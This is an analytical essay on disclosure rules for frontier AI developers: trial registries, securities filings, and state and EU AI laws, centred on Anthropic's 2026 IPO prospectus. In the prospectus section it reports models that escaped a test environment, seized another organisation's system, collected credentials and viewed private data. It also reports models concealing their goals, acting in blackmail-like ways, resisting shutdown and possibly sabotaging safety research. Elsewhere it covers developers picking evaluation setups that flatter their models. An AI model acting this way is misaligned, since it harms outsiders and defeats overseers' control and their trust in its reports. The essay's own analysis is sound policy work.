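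Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) found that drug companies became more than twice as likely to drop a project after a competitor abandoned one in the same market using the same technology. This may save money and spare patients from pointless trials, even if the company that paid for the failure gets nothing for it. Krieger studied news of competitors' failures in general, not the effect of the registry.

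Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor (2022) came closer to measuring what companies lost because of the 2007 law. They found that private drug developers became more likely to sell shares to the public after the law. One reason to stay private is to keep information from rivals, and the law had already taken away some of that advantage. The finding suggests that this secrecy had been valuable to developers. Neither study shows whether companies start fewer trials because competitors can see their plans, which would be the law's most serious harm.

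Drug companies can tolerate registration more easily than AI developers could, because patents protect drug companies better. A registry of AI safety tests could leave out training methods, but it might still reveal that a new model exists and what its developer expects it to be able to do.

### Why a dated plan helps a stranger

A registry entry shows that a trial exists, what its main outcome is and when it should finish. Outsiders can use it to check whether the results are missing after the deadline, and whether the reported main outcome differs from the registered one. They can do this without access to the company and publish what they find without its permission.

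A computer program can find missing results by going through hundreds of thousands of registry entries and listing the overdue ones, so a small university team has been able to keep its tracker running for years. Finding altered results takes much more work, because a person who understands the medicine has to compare the plan with the article. Sim and Detmer proposed in 2005 that researchers should put trial reports into a database that computers could search and analyse, which would have made this comparison easier. Language models can now do much of the reading, but like people, they can't tell whether results were altered if the plan is too vague.

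### Registering AI evaluations before they run

An AI developer could register its safety evaluations in the same way. The entry would name the exact version of the model, the test, the tools and instructions the model will have, the number of attempts, the score that would count as dangerous and the date the results are due. Outsiders could then check whether the system card left out a registered test or reported an easier measure than the one planned. This would weaken the excuse Dye identified, that a silent company may have nothing to report, because outsiders would know a result was due.

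Some elements of registration already exist in AI. In safety frameworks, developers name some dangers and thresholds in advance, though they can usually choose the details of each test later. At workshops attached to the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, machine-learning researchers submitted plans for review before they ran their experiments. But AI testing differs from a clinical trial in ways that make registration easier to evade.

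The biggest difference is that AI tests are cheap to repeat. A large drug trial takes years and needs an ethics committee and hundreds of patients, so a company can't easily run it in secret first. A developer can run many safety tests privately in an afternoon, look at the scores and then register the one it likes. Suppose it tries 10 setups, each with a 20% chance of giving a reassuring score by luck. The chance that at least one does is

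1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Registration would catch much of this, because the developer would have to rerun the chosen setup, with only a 20% chance of being as lucky again. But some setups give reassuring scores every time, for instance because the instructions are poor or the model lacks a tool that a real attacker would give it. A developer that finds such a setup can register it, follow the plan exactly and still publish a misleading result.

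AI models and tests also change often. A plan registered in January may name a model version that the developer has replaced by March, and a better test may have come out by then. Developers would have to amend many entries for good reasons, and outsiders would struggle to spot the few amendments made for bad ones. Requiring a dated explanation for each change would help, but COMPare's experience suggests that people often leave it out.

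Publishing a plan could also spoil the test, because a later model might be trained on the questions or recognise that it was taking the test. A developer could avoid this by first publishing only a hash of the plan, as Anthropic and OpenAI could do with their cryptography findings, and then publishing the plan itself with the results.

Registering a standing policy would probably work better than registering each run. A developer could commit to running a particular set of tests before every release, using the strongest setup it knows of, and to reporting how many times it had already tried them. Outsiders would need access to the developer's computer logs to check that count. Alternatively, an outside evaluator could choose the setup and promise in advance to publish whatever it finds. More than 300 journals already offer something similar, called Registered Reports, in which reviewers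 accept or reject a study before anyone knows the results.

Someone would still have to refuse unregistered evaluations. Medical editors could do this because researchers needed their journals, but a frontier developer can publish a system card on its own website. Governments and large companies that buy AI models could insist on registration if they were willing to reject models whose evaluations were unregistered.

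An outsider with access to a released model can often repeat a safety test within days, whereas nobody can rerun a ten-year heart trial to check whether the sponsor told the truth. Advance registration would therefore be most useful for AI tests that outsiders can't repeat, such as those on unreleased models or on versions without safeguards.

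## What securities disclosure achieved

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a long account of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of the rules, can delay the sale until the company answers its questions. The SEC can therefore stop a company from raising money when it needs the stock market to do so, a power that medical editors lacked over drug companies even though they could refuse to publish a trial.

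### How the system works

Congress created the securities disclosure system after the stock-market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs companies whose shares already trade. A company going public files a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, managers and major contracts. The prospectus also has a section on risk factors, the things that could go wrong.

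SEC staff read the draft, ask questions and make the company revise it, but they don't verify its claims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice on its cover that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

Once a company's shares trade publicly, it has to publish an annual report, shorter reports during the year, and notices of certain major events within four business days. An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts but not the risk factors, so a statement there about runaway AI gets far less checking than the profit figures.

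Investors can also enforce the rules themselves. If a registration statement contains a falsehood, or misleads by leaving out a fact, people who bought the shares can recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care, so their lawyers go through a prospectus line by line. For later reports, investors usually have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. In either case, the false or missing fact must be "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

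Unlike most mandated disclosures, securities filings have thousands of professional readers, including analysts, fund managers and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls). These readers still miss a lot of fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

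### Did the 1930s laws help investors?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought nobody had shown the laws did any good. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared new shares from the 1920s with new shares from 1949 to 1955, when companies had to register them. If disclosure protected buyers from bad or overpriced companies, new shares should have done better relative to the rest of the market under the law.

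After one year, new shares in both periods had fallen about 18% behind the market. After five years, the earlier shares were about 42% behind and the later ones about 30%. Stigler thought most of the differences too uncertain to count as evidence for the law. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that Stigler's data contained errors, and that even his own figures mostly showed better results in the later period. The comparison is a weak test because the first group of companies faced the Depression and the second the postwar boom.

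Carol Simon's *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (1989) separated companies by where their shares traded. The New York Stock Exchange already made companies disclose a lot, and average returns on new shares there didn't change after the law. On smaller exchanges, investors had overpaid for the shares of new companies before the law but not after it. Returns also varied less in both groups after the law. The law seems to have helped most where investors had the least information, and an average across all companies would tend to hide this difference.

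George Benston tested the effect of the 1934 law in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973). Before the law, companies on the New York exchange already published balance sheets and profits, and most had auditors. About 62% also published their sales. Benston compared the shares of these companies with those of the other 38%, which now had to disclose sales too. He found no clear difference in returns or risk, and concluded that the law had brought investors no measurable benefit.

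Benston's design can detect only the value of disclosing sales. Investors who already knew a company's profits might have gained little from that extra figure. The law also subjected both groups to SEC enforcement and new liability at the same time, so comparing them would not show a benefit shared by every company.

### When the rules reached smaller companies

A 1964 change in the law made a better test possible. Until then, the reporting rules covered companies on stock exchanges but not most companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers. Congress extended the rules to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold soon fell to 500.

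In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared companies newly covered by the 1964 law with listed companies, which had followed the rules for decades. Between the time the law was first proposed and the time it took effect, shares in the companies most affected gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than shares in listed companies, after the usual adjustments for risk. The same shares also rose about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

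The larger estimate covers more than a year, so other news could have affected it. The smaller one is harder to attribute to other news, because companies began complying at different times.

A company's share price can rise without the company becoming more valuable. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, but its managers can quietly divert $10 million of that to themselves. Outside investors will pay only $90 million for it. If disclosure stops the diversion, the shares rise to $100 million, a gain of 11%, although the company produces nothing extra. Greenstone and his co-authors accept that they can't tell how much of the gain they measured came from insiders in this way. Shareholders still gained, and stopping such diversion is one purpose of disclosure.

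Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz's *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005) shows the drawbacks more clearly. It examines the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service that quoted prices for small companies' shares. A 1999 rule required companies on the board to file reports with the SEC or leave. More than 2,600 left, about three-quarters of those that hadn't been filing. Many moved to the Pink Sheets, a market with hardly any disclosure rules.

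Companies that stayed and began to file saw their share prices rise, and investors could trade the shares more easily. The same happened to companies that had been filing all along, perhaps because they no longer shared a market with so many that told investors nothing. But the companies that began filing had chosen to do so, presumably because they expected to gain, so their results don't show what would have happened to the companies that left if they had filed. Some of those that left were probably hiding something, and others were too small to afford lawyers and accountants.

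A frontier AI developer can easily afford the paperwork, but it can stay out of the disclosure system by raising money privately. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the time it published its accounts, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the filing.

### Safety records that were already public

Securities law exists for investors, but Congress has sometimes used it to protect other people. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, including serious violations, proposed fines and deaths. They also had to publish a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

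The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, where anyone could look up a mine. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett could therefore isolate the effect of giving investors information that was already public. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), they compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners didn't, before and after the change.

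Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at mines in the first group relative to the second. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, so a mine with 200 workers would have needed about two more to produce the same amount. Christensen and his co-authors found signs that safety improved partly because of the stock market's reaction. The same numbers were already on a government website, but executives apparently found them harder to ignore in a report to shareholders.

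Another possible explanation is that inspectors and the public put extra pressure on listed owners after the Upper Big Branch disaster, because that mine's owner was a listed company. The researchers looked for such effects and concluded that the new reports explained the change better. Mines also report their own injuries to the agency, so an embarrassed owner might report fewer of them. But inspectors write the citations, and those fell by nearly as much.

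British companies responded similarly when they had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports from 2013. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) studied companies whose plants already reported emissions under the European carbon-trading scheme. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, without a noticeable fall in profit margins.

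These are the most encouraging results in the securities literature for anyone who hopes that disclosure will make AI safer, but they depended on reliable data. Government inspectors wrote the mining citations, counted them the same way at every mine and could close a dangerous one. Nobody inspects AI developers like that, so if developers had to put safety information in their annual reports, each would largely choose what to count.

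### Do risk factors tell investors anything?

Companies have long had to list risk factors when they sell new shares, and since December 2005 most have also had to include them in their annual reports. The typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, according to Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017). Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all the growth.

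Lawyers list many risks because omitting one can bring a lawsuit, while including one that never materialises has almost no downside. The SEC tried to restrain this in 2020 by requiring companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a short summary. Anthropic's risk factor section is about six times the 15-page threshold.

The lists still contain some information. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it and emphasised the kinds they faced. Investors took notice, since the riskiness of the shares changed in line with what companies had written. Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu (2013) found that share prices became more volatile after a company added risk language. However, the effect came more from changes across whole industries than from changes at a single company, as one would expect if many companies copy each other's warnings.

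Specific warnings are more useful than general ones. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how often companies' risk factors named particular people, places, dates and amounts. When the risk factors were more specific, investors reacted more strongly and analysts were better at judging the companies' risk. On this measure, a warning that gives the number of incidents and how long each one lasted would score much higher than "Our models could act in unexpected ways", which has no such details.

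Investors can be slow to notice changes in company reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but companies that had rewritten a lot tended to have worse news later. An investor who bet against those companies and bought ones that had changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict. The results were strongest for changes to risk factors.

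"Lazy Prices" gives the example of Baxter, a medical equipment maker that added language about regulators' scrutiny of its infusion pumps to its February 2010 report. Its share price fell only that spring, as the trouble became news, and in May the government ordered a recall. Anyone could have found the new sentences by comparing the report with the previous one. The delay is probably shorter now that a language model can compare two reports in seconds and traders know about the study, but someone still has to decide that the difference matters.

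A company also can't safely describe something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data *could* harm its business, although it knew that a developer had already passed the data of tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the case. A federal appeals court later let investors sue over the same wording, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. This rule gives a company selling shares a strong reason to report past accidents when it warns about future ones.

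### What Anthropic had to reveal

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1, and published the full document on October 26. Some of the contents had leaked by then. On October 2, for example, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) covered the company's warnings about its relations with the US government.

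Risk factors take up 69,800 of the roughly 240,000 words in Anthropic's IPO filing, or 29%, and would take an ordinary reader nearly five hours to read. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the section is more than four times as long as Meta's was when it went public (15,600 words). The next longest in the comparison, from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, was 50,400 words. But length alone doesn't show candour. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly produce sprawling lists.

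The more useful parts are the facts that Anthropic had not published before, or had published in much less detail.

| Subject | What Anthropic revealed |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms |
| Security | it delayed training its next frontier base model by more than a month to improve protection against theft |
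| Escapes from tests | four models reached real outside systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours |
| Regulators | the Federal Trade Commission demanded material on privacy, consumer protection and product safety in October |
| Customers | the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue |

The figure for rule-breaking may be the most interesting to outsiders, because only Anthropic could have known it. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz notes. If the share was the same in that quarter as over the nine months, then

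revenue from rule-breaking customers = 5% to 7% of $16.8 billion ≈ $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion in three months.

Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that some outside experts think much of the billion dollars came from distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The figure is not a measure of what people paid Anthropic to build weapons. Investors care about it because the revenue could disappear if Anthropic enforced its rules. People worried about misuse would want to know how much came from rivals copying the model and how much from criminals using it.

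The escapes happened during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. The models were supposed to have no web access, but a mistake left their test environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model kept working on a task that couldn't be completed and found a stored password. The model then took administrator control of another organisation's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's private data, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

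Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight or coordinate with each other. It suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed. The rule used against Facebook may help explain why Anthropic gave so much detail. Anthropic was warning investors that AI systems might act outside human control, and presenting this as hypothetical would have been dangerous after four of its own models had broken into real systems.

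Developers often say they would slow down for safety, and outsiders can rarely check. Anthropic's disclosure is useful evidence because the company told investors, under threat of liability, that it had delayed training to protect its weights. It also warned that similar delays could let competitors pull ahead. But outsiders can't tell from the warning whether the new protections are good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

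The public learned mostly about Anthropic's finances. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, treats the filing as the first real look at them. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces. All three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it. Because they have a stake in Anthropic, they aren't neutral outside judges of its models.

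Even professional readers reached different figures for Anthropic's computing commitments. Fried's article gives $637 billion, Mills gives $750 billion, and Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion, probably because they are counting different contracts. A number that large shouldn't be ambiguous, but readers now have a document to argue about, whereas before October they would have had only rumours to compare.

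### Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe

Anthropic warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it, or if it is highly autonomous. The company also explains some ways it could lose control, and these explanations are more informative than the warning. Nolan picks out one about Anthropic's reliance on its own models. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could sabotage the work meant to detect it or introduce flaws into the next model's training.

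Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result". Mills highlights related admissions that AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown, and that they may soon do more work than human reviewers can follow. Anthropic also warns that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

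Anthropic warns that it could suffer even if it makes no mistakes. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a serious accident at any frontier developer could turn the public against the industry and bring sweeping regulation. The value of an investment in Anthropic therefore also depends on its rivals' safety work.

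Mills calls the document "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger quite a lot. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats keeping models under control as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wants investors to see both a grand mission and a normal business.

Mills and Nolan are using different standards. Mills is right by the standards of a prospectus, because no other company of this size has told investors that its product might endanger humanity. But Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The rules for risk factors don't require a company to estimate how likely each risk is, and a reader who knew only that catastrophe was one of many risks would probably guess a much lower number.

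Mowshowitz also finds statements about strategy that could prove more important than the warnings. Anthropic doesn't intend to slow frontier AI development unilaterally. Its plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. The company has told investors that safety measures might not keep up with its models' abilities, and that its business depends on increasing those abilities as fast as it can. An assessment of its safety framework needs to consider these two statements together.

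### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic presents every harm in its prospectus, including job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power, as a risk to its own profits. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention deskilling, in which people gradually lose abilities because they let a machine do their work.

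He is right that the law makes companies tell investors what is material to investors. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a small charity's computers and the company settles the claim for $10 million. The break-in might ruin the charity, but the settlement is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. The company might still have to report the break-in if it pointed to a larger problem, as the four escapes did, but not because of the harm to the charity.

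Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the burdens its products place on other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware, where it is incorporated, already requires such companies to give shareholders a statement on this at least every two years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the statement, and Chakravorti finds that Anthropic has described its efforts but not the results.

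Some of Chakravorti's examples would be hard to put in a company's own account, such as the people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and the Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text. Neither case involved an Anthropic product. He is more convincing when he asks who checks the AI's work and whether that person has the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti also argues that harm to the public will eventually cost shareholders money. Where such a loss is likely and large, Anthropic already has a legal duty to disclose it, so his second document matters most for harms the company will never have to pay for.

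The opposing argument is that companies' statements to investors are more credible than their statements to the public because lying to investors is expensive. The State of AI, a website that follows the industry, points out that warnings about existential risk have long done Anthropic little harm and have even helped its brand. But the company can be liable for a risk factor it discloses to investors. Ortutay quotes a similar defence from Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, who says the requirement to set out risks clearly is one of the great things about American markets.

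There is some evidence that liability makes companies take more care. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) compared risk warnings from before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports. When the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of shareholder lawsuits gave more of them, updated them more often and wrote them in plainer language. The gap narrowed once all companies had to include them.

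However, liability encourages care only about what might lead to a lawsuit. It works well for the four escapes, because an investor could later prove that Anthropic knew about them. It is less effective for existential risk, because a company that overstates the danger is unlikely to lose a case, and if one understates it and humanity dies out, no one will be alive to sue. The specific, checkable admissions in the prospectus therefore deserve more trust than its broad statements about humanity's future.

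Shareholders also have limited power to act on what they read. After the offering, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally chooses the majority of the board. This may protect Anthropic's safety work from impatient investors, but it also limits investors who think the company is taking too many risks. They can sell their shares but can't easily make it change course, so the pressure that seems to have improved mine safety would be weaker here.

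### SpaceX, OpenAI and companies already on the market

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo' Money & Mo' Problems”*). The risk factors in its filing took up 38 of more than 250 pages, about half the proportion in Anthropic's. Those pages also cover risks from SpaceX's rocket and satellite network businesses.

The two filings can be checked against each other because Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. Fried reports that the payments were $1.25 billion a month when SpaceX filed, and that Anthropic now expects them to reach $3.1 billion. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If one company described the deal inaccurately, the other's filing might reveal the error. However, the SEC lets companies black out some commercially sensitive terms when they file contracts, which limits such comparisons.

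OpenAI has published no prospectus. Parekh wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all filed drafts by June. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering a delay. By December 1, it had moved the offering to the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors had shown less interest than OpenAI hoped, and the company had cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

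As long as OpenAI can raise enough money this way, the public won't see a list of risks for which the company is liable to shareholders. Private investors may get much of the same information, but under confidentiality agreements. *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that goes ahead with an offering must publish the S-1 and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Outsiders can then see what changed. Almazora notes that Reuters had seen a confidential version of Anthropic's S-1 with a shorter risk section, so the passages added since then would be a sensible place to start reading.

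Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have filed reports for years, but their size makes the reports less revealing about AI. Alphabet takes in more than $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising. An accident that would fill several pages of Anthropic's prospectus might be too small for Alphabet to mention, even if it did the same harm.

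## What AI disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to both publicly traded and private AI developers. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of it. The three states require companies to publish their safety policies and a summary of their safety tests, but not how they build their models, where disclosure has fallen most. The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure and gives a regulator the power to verify it.

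### Who SB 53 covers

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

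The compute threshold is about 320 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. By the formula that applied to GPT-3, a model that uses 1 trillion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or 17 trillion tokens.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a current model because frontier developers have stopped publishing parameter counts, token counts and compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI estimates that put only three models above the threshold in May 2026: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. That list is probably too short, since it includes no Anthropic models even though Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 before the law took effect.

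Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a small model trained on a larger one's outputs can be very capable. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that too broad a threshold would burden fairly harmless models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and look for ones outsiders can verify. But the department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the thresholds.

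### What the public sees

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and protects the weights of unreleased models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Developers therefore don't have to cover ordinary fraud, bias or harm to individual users in the framework.

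The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must then follow them, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This is the strongest part of the law because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A company that finds its framework too demanding can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

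Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most companies would put on a product page anyway. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

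Anthropic and OpenAI already published more than SB 53 requires before it passed. The law's main effects should therefore be to make less forthcoming companies publish more and to keep Anthropic and OpenAI from quietly dropping a practice.

A company must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to third parties other than evaluators. It can therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without telling the public anything about it.

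### What only the authorities see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They do not have to submit the full assessments.

Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can send in reports too.

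The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as an incident. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

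Both kinds of filing are exempt from California's public records law. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Starting in January 2027, it will also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Because so few companies are covered, the office will struggle to include specific details without revealing which company they concern.

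Some information may reach the state through employees. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer can't punish covered employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It also can't use a contract to prevent such reports, so a promise like the one in DeepMind's London contracts wouldn't stop an employee in California from making one. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

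SB 53's whistleblower protection could become one of the law's more useful parts, because employees exposed more of the corporate frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study than auditors or the SEC did. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

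### What nobody outside the company sees

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand, so California's attorney general would have to investigate to find out whether a company had hidden an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

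SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A large developer that breaks this rule, fails to file a required document or departs from its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. The fines don't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they also have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

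A million-dollar fine is very little to these companies. It equals about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but a company wouldn't reveal something that could lose it a large customer just to avoid the fine.

### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and code of practice |
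|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | same | same | 10^25 operations, or designation by regulators, for the full duties; lighter duties from about 10^23 |
| Content | safety framework, report with each release, summaries of internal risk, incidents within 15 days | as California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a list of major owners | as California, but incidents within 72 hours; also an audit report | model evaluations, risk assessments, security measures, incidents within 2 to 15 days, training-data summary |
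| Recipient | public; Office of Emergency Services | public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | public; emergency management agency and attorney general | mainly the European Commission; public for the training-data summary |
| Verification | none required | none required | annual independent audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate models; code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
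| Penalty | up to $1 million per violation | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and release reports it requires as identical to California's. The wording differs slightly. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Companies also need the New York office's agreement to submit their summaries of internal risk on any schedule other than quarterly.

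The more important difference is that New York's office can write new rules, including further reporting requirements, so it can respond to uninformative filings without waiting for the legislature. For example, it could require more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). However, New York dropped the whistleblower protections that an earlier draft included, as CSIS points out.

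Illinois is the first state to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from relying on companies' own documents to having someone verify them.

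The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report with redactions. The state also receives the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has read the unredacted report.

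The auditor checks whether the company has a framework and follows it, so a company that follows a weak framework can pass.

The company also picks and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the firms that audited their pollution. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had someone recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois bans financial ties between a company and its auditor, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired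 the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

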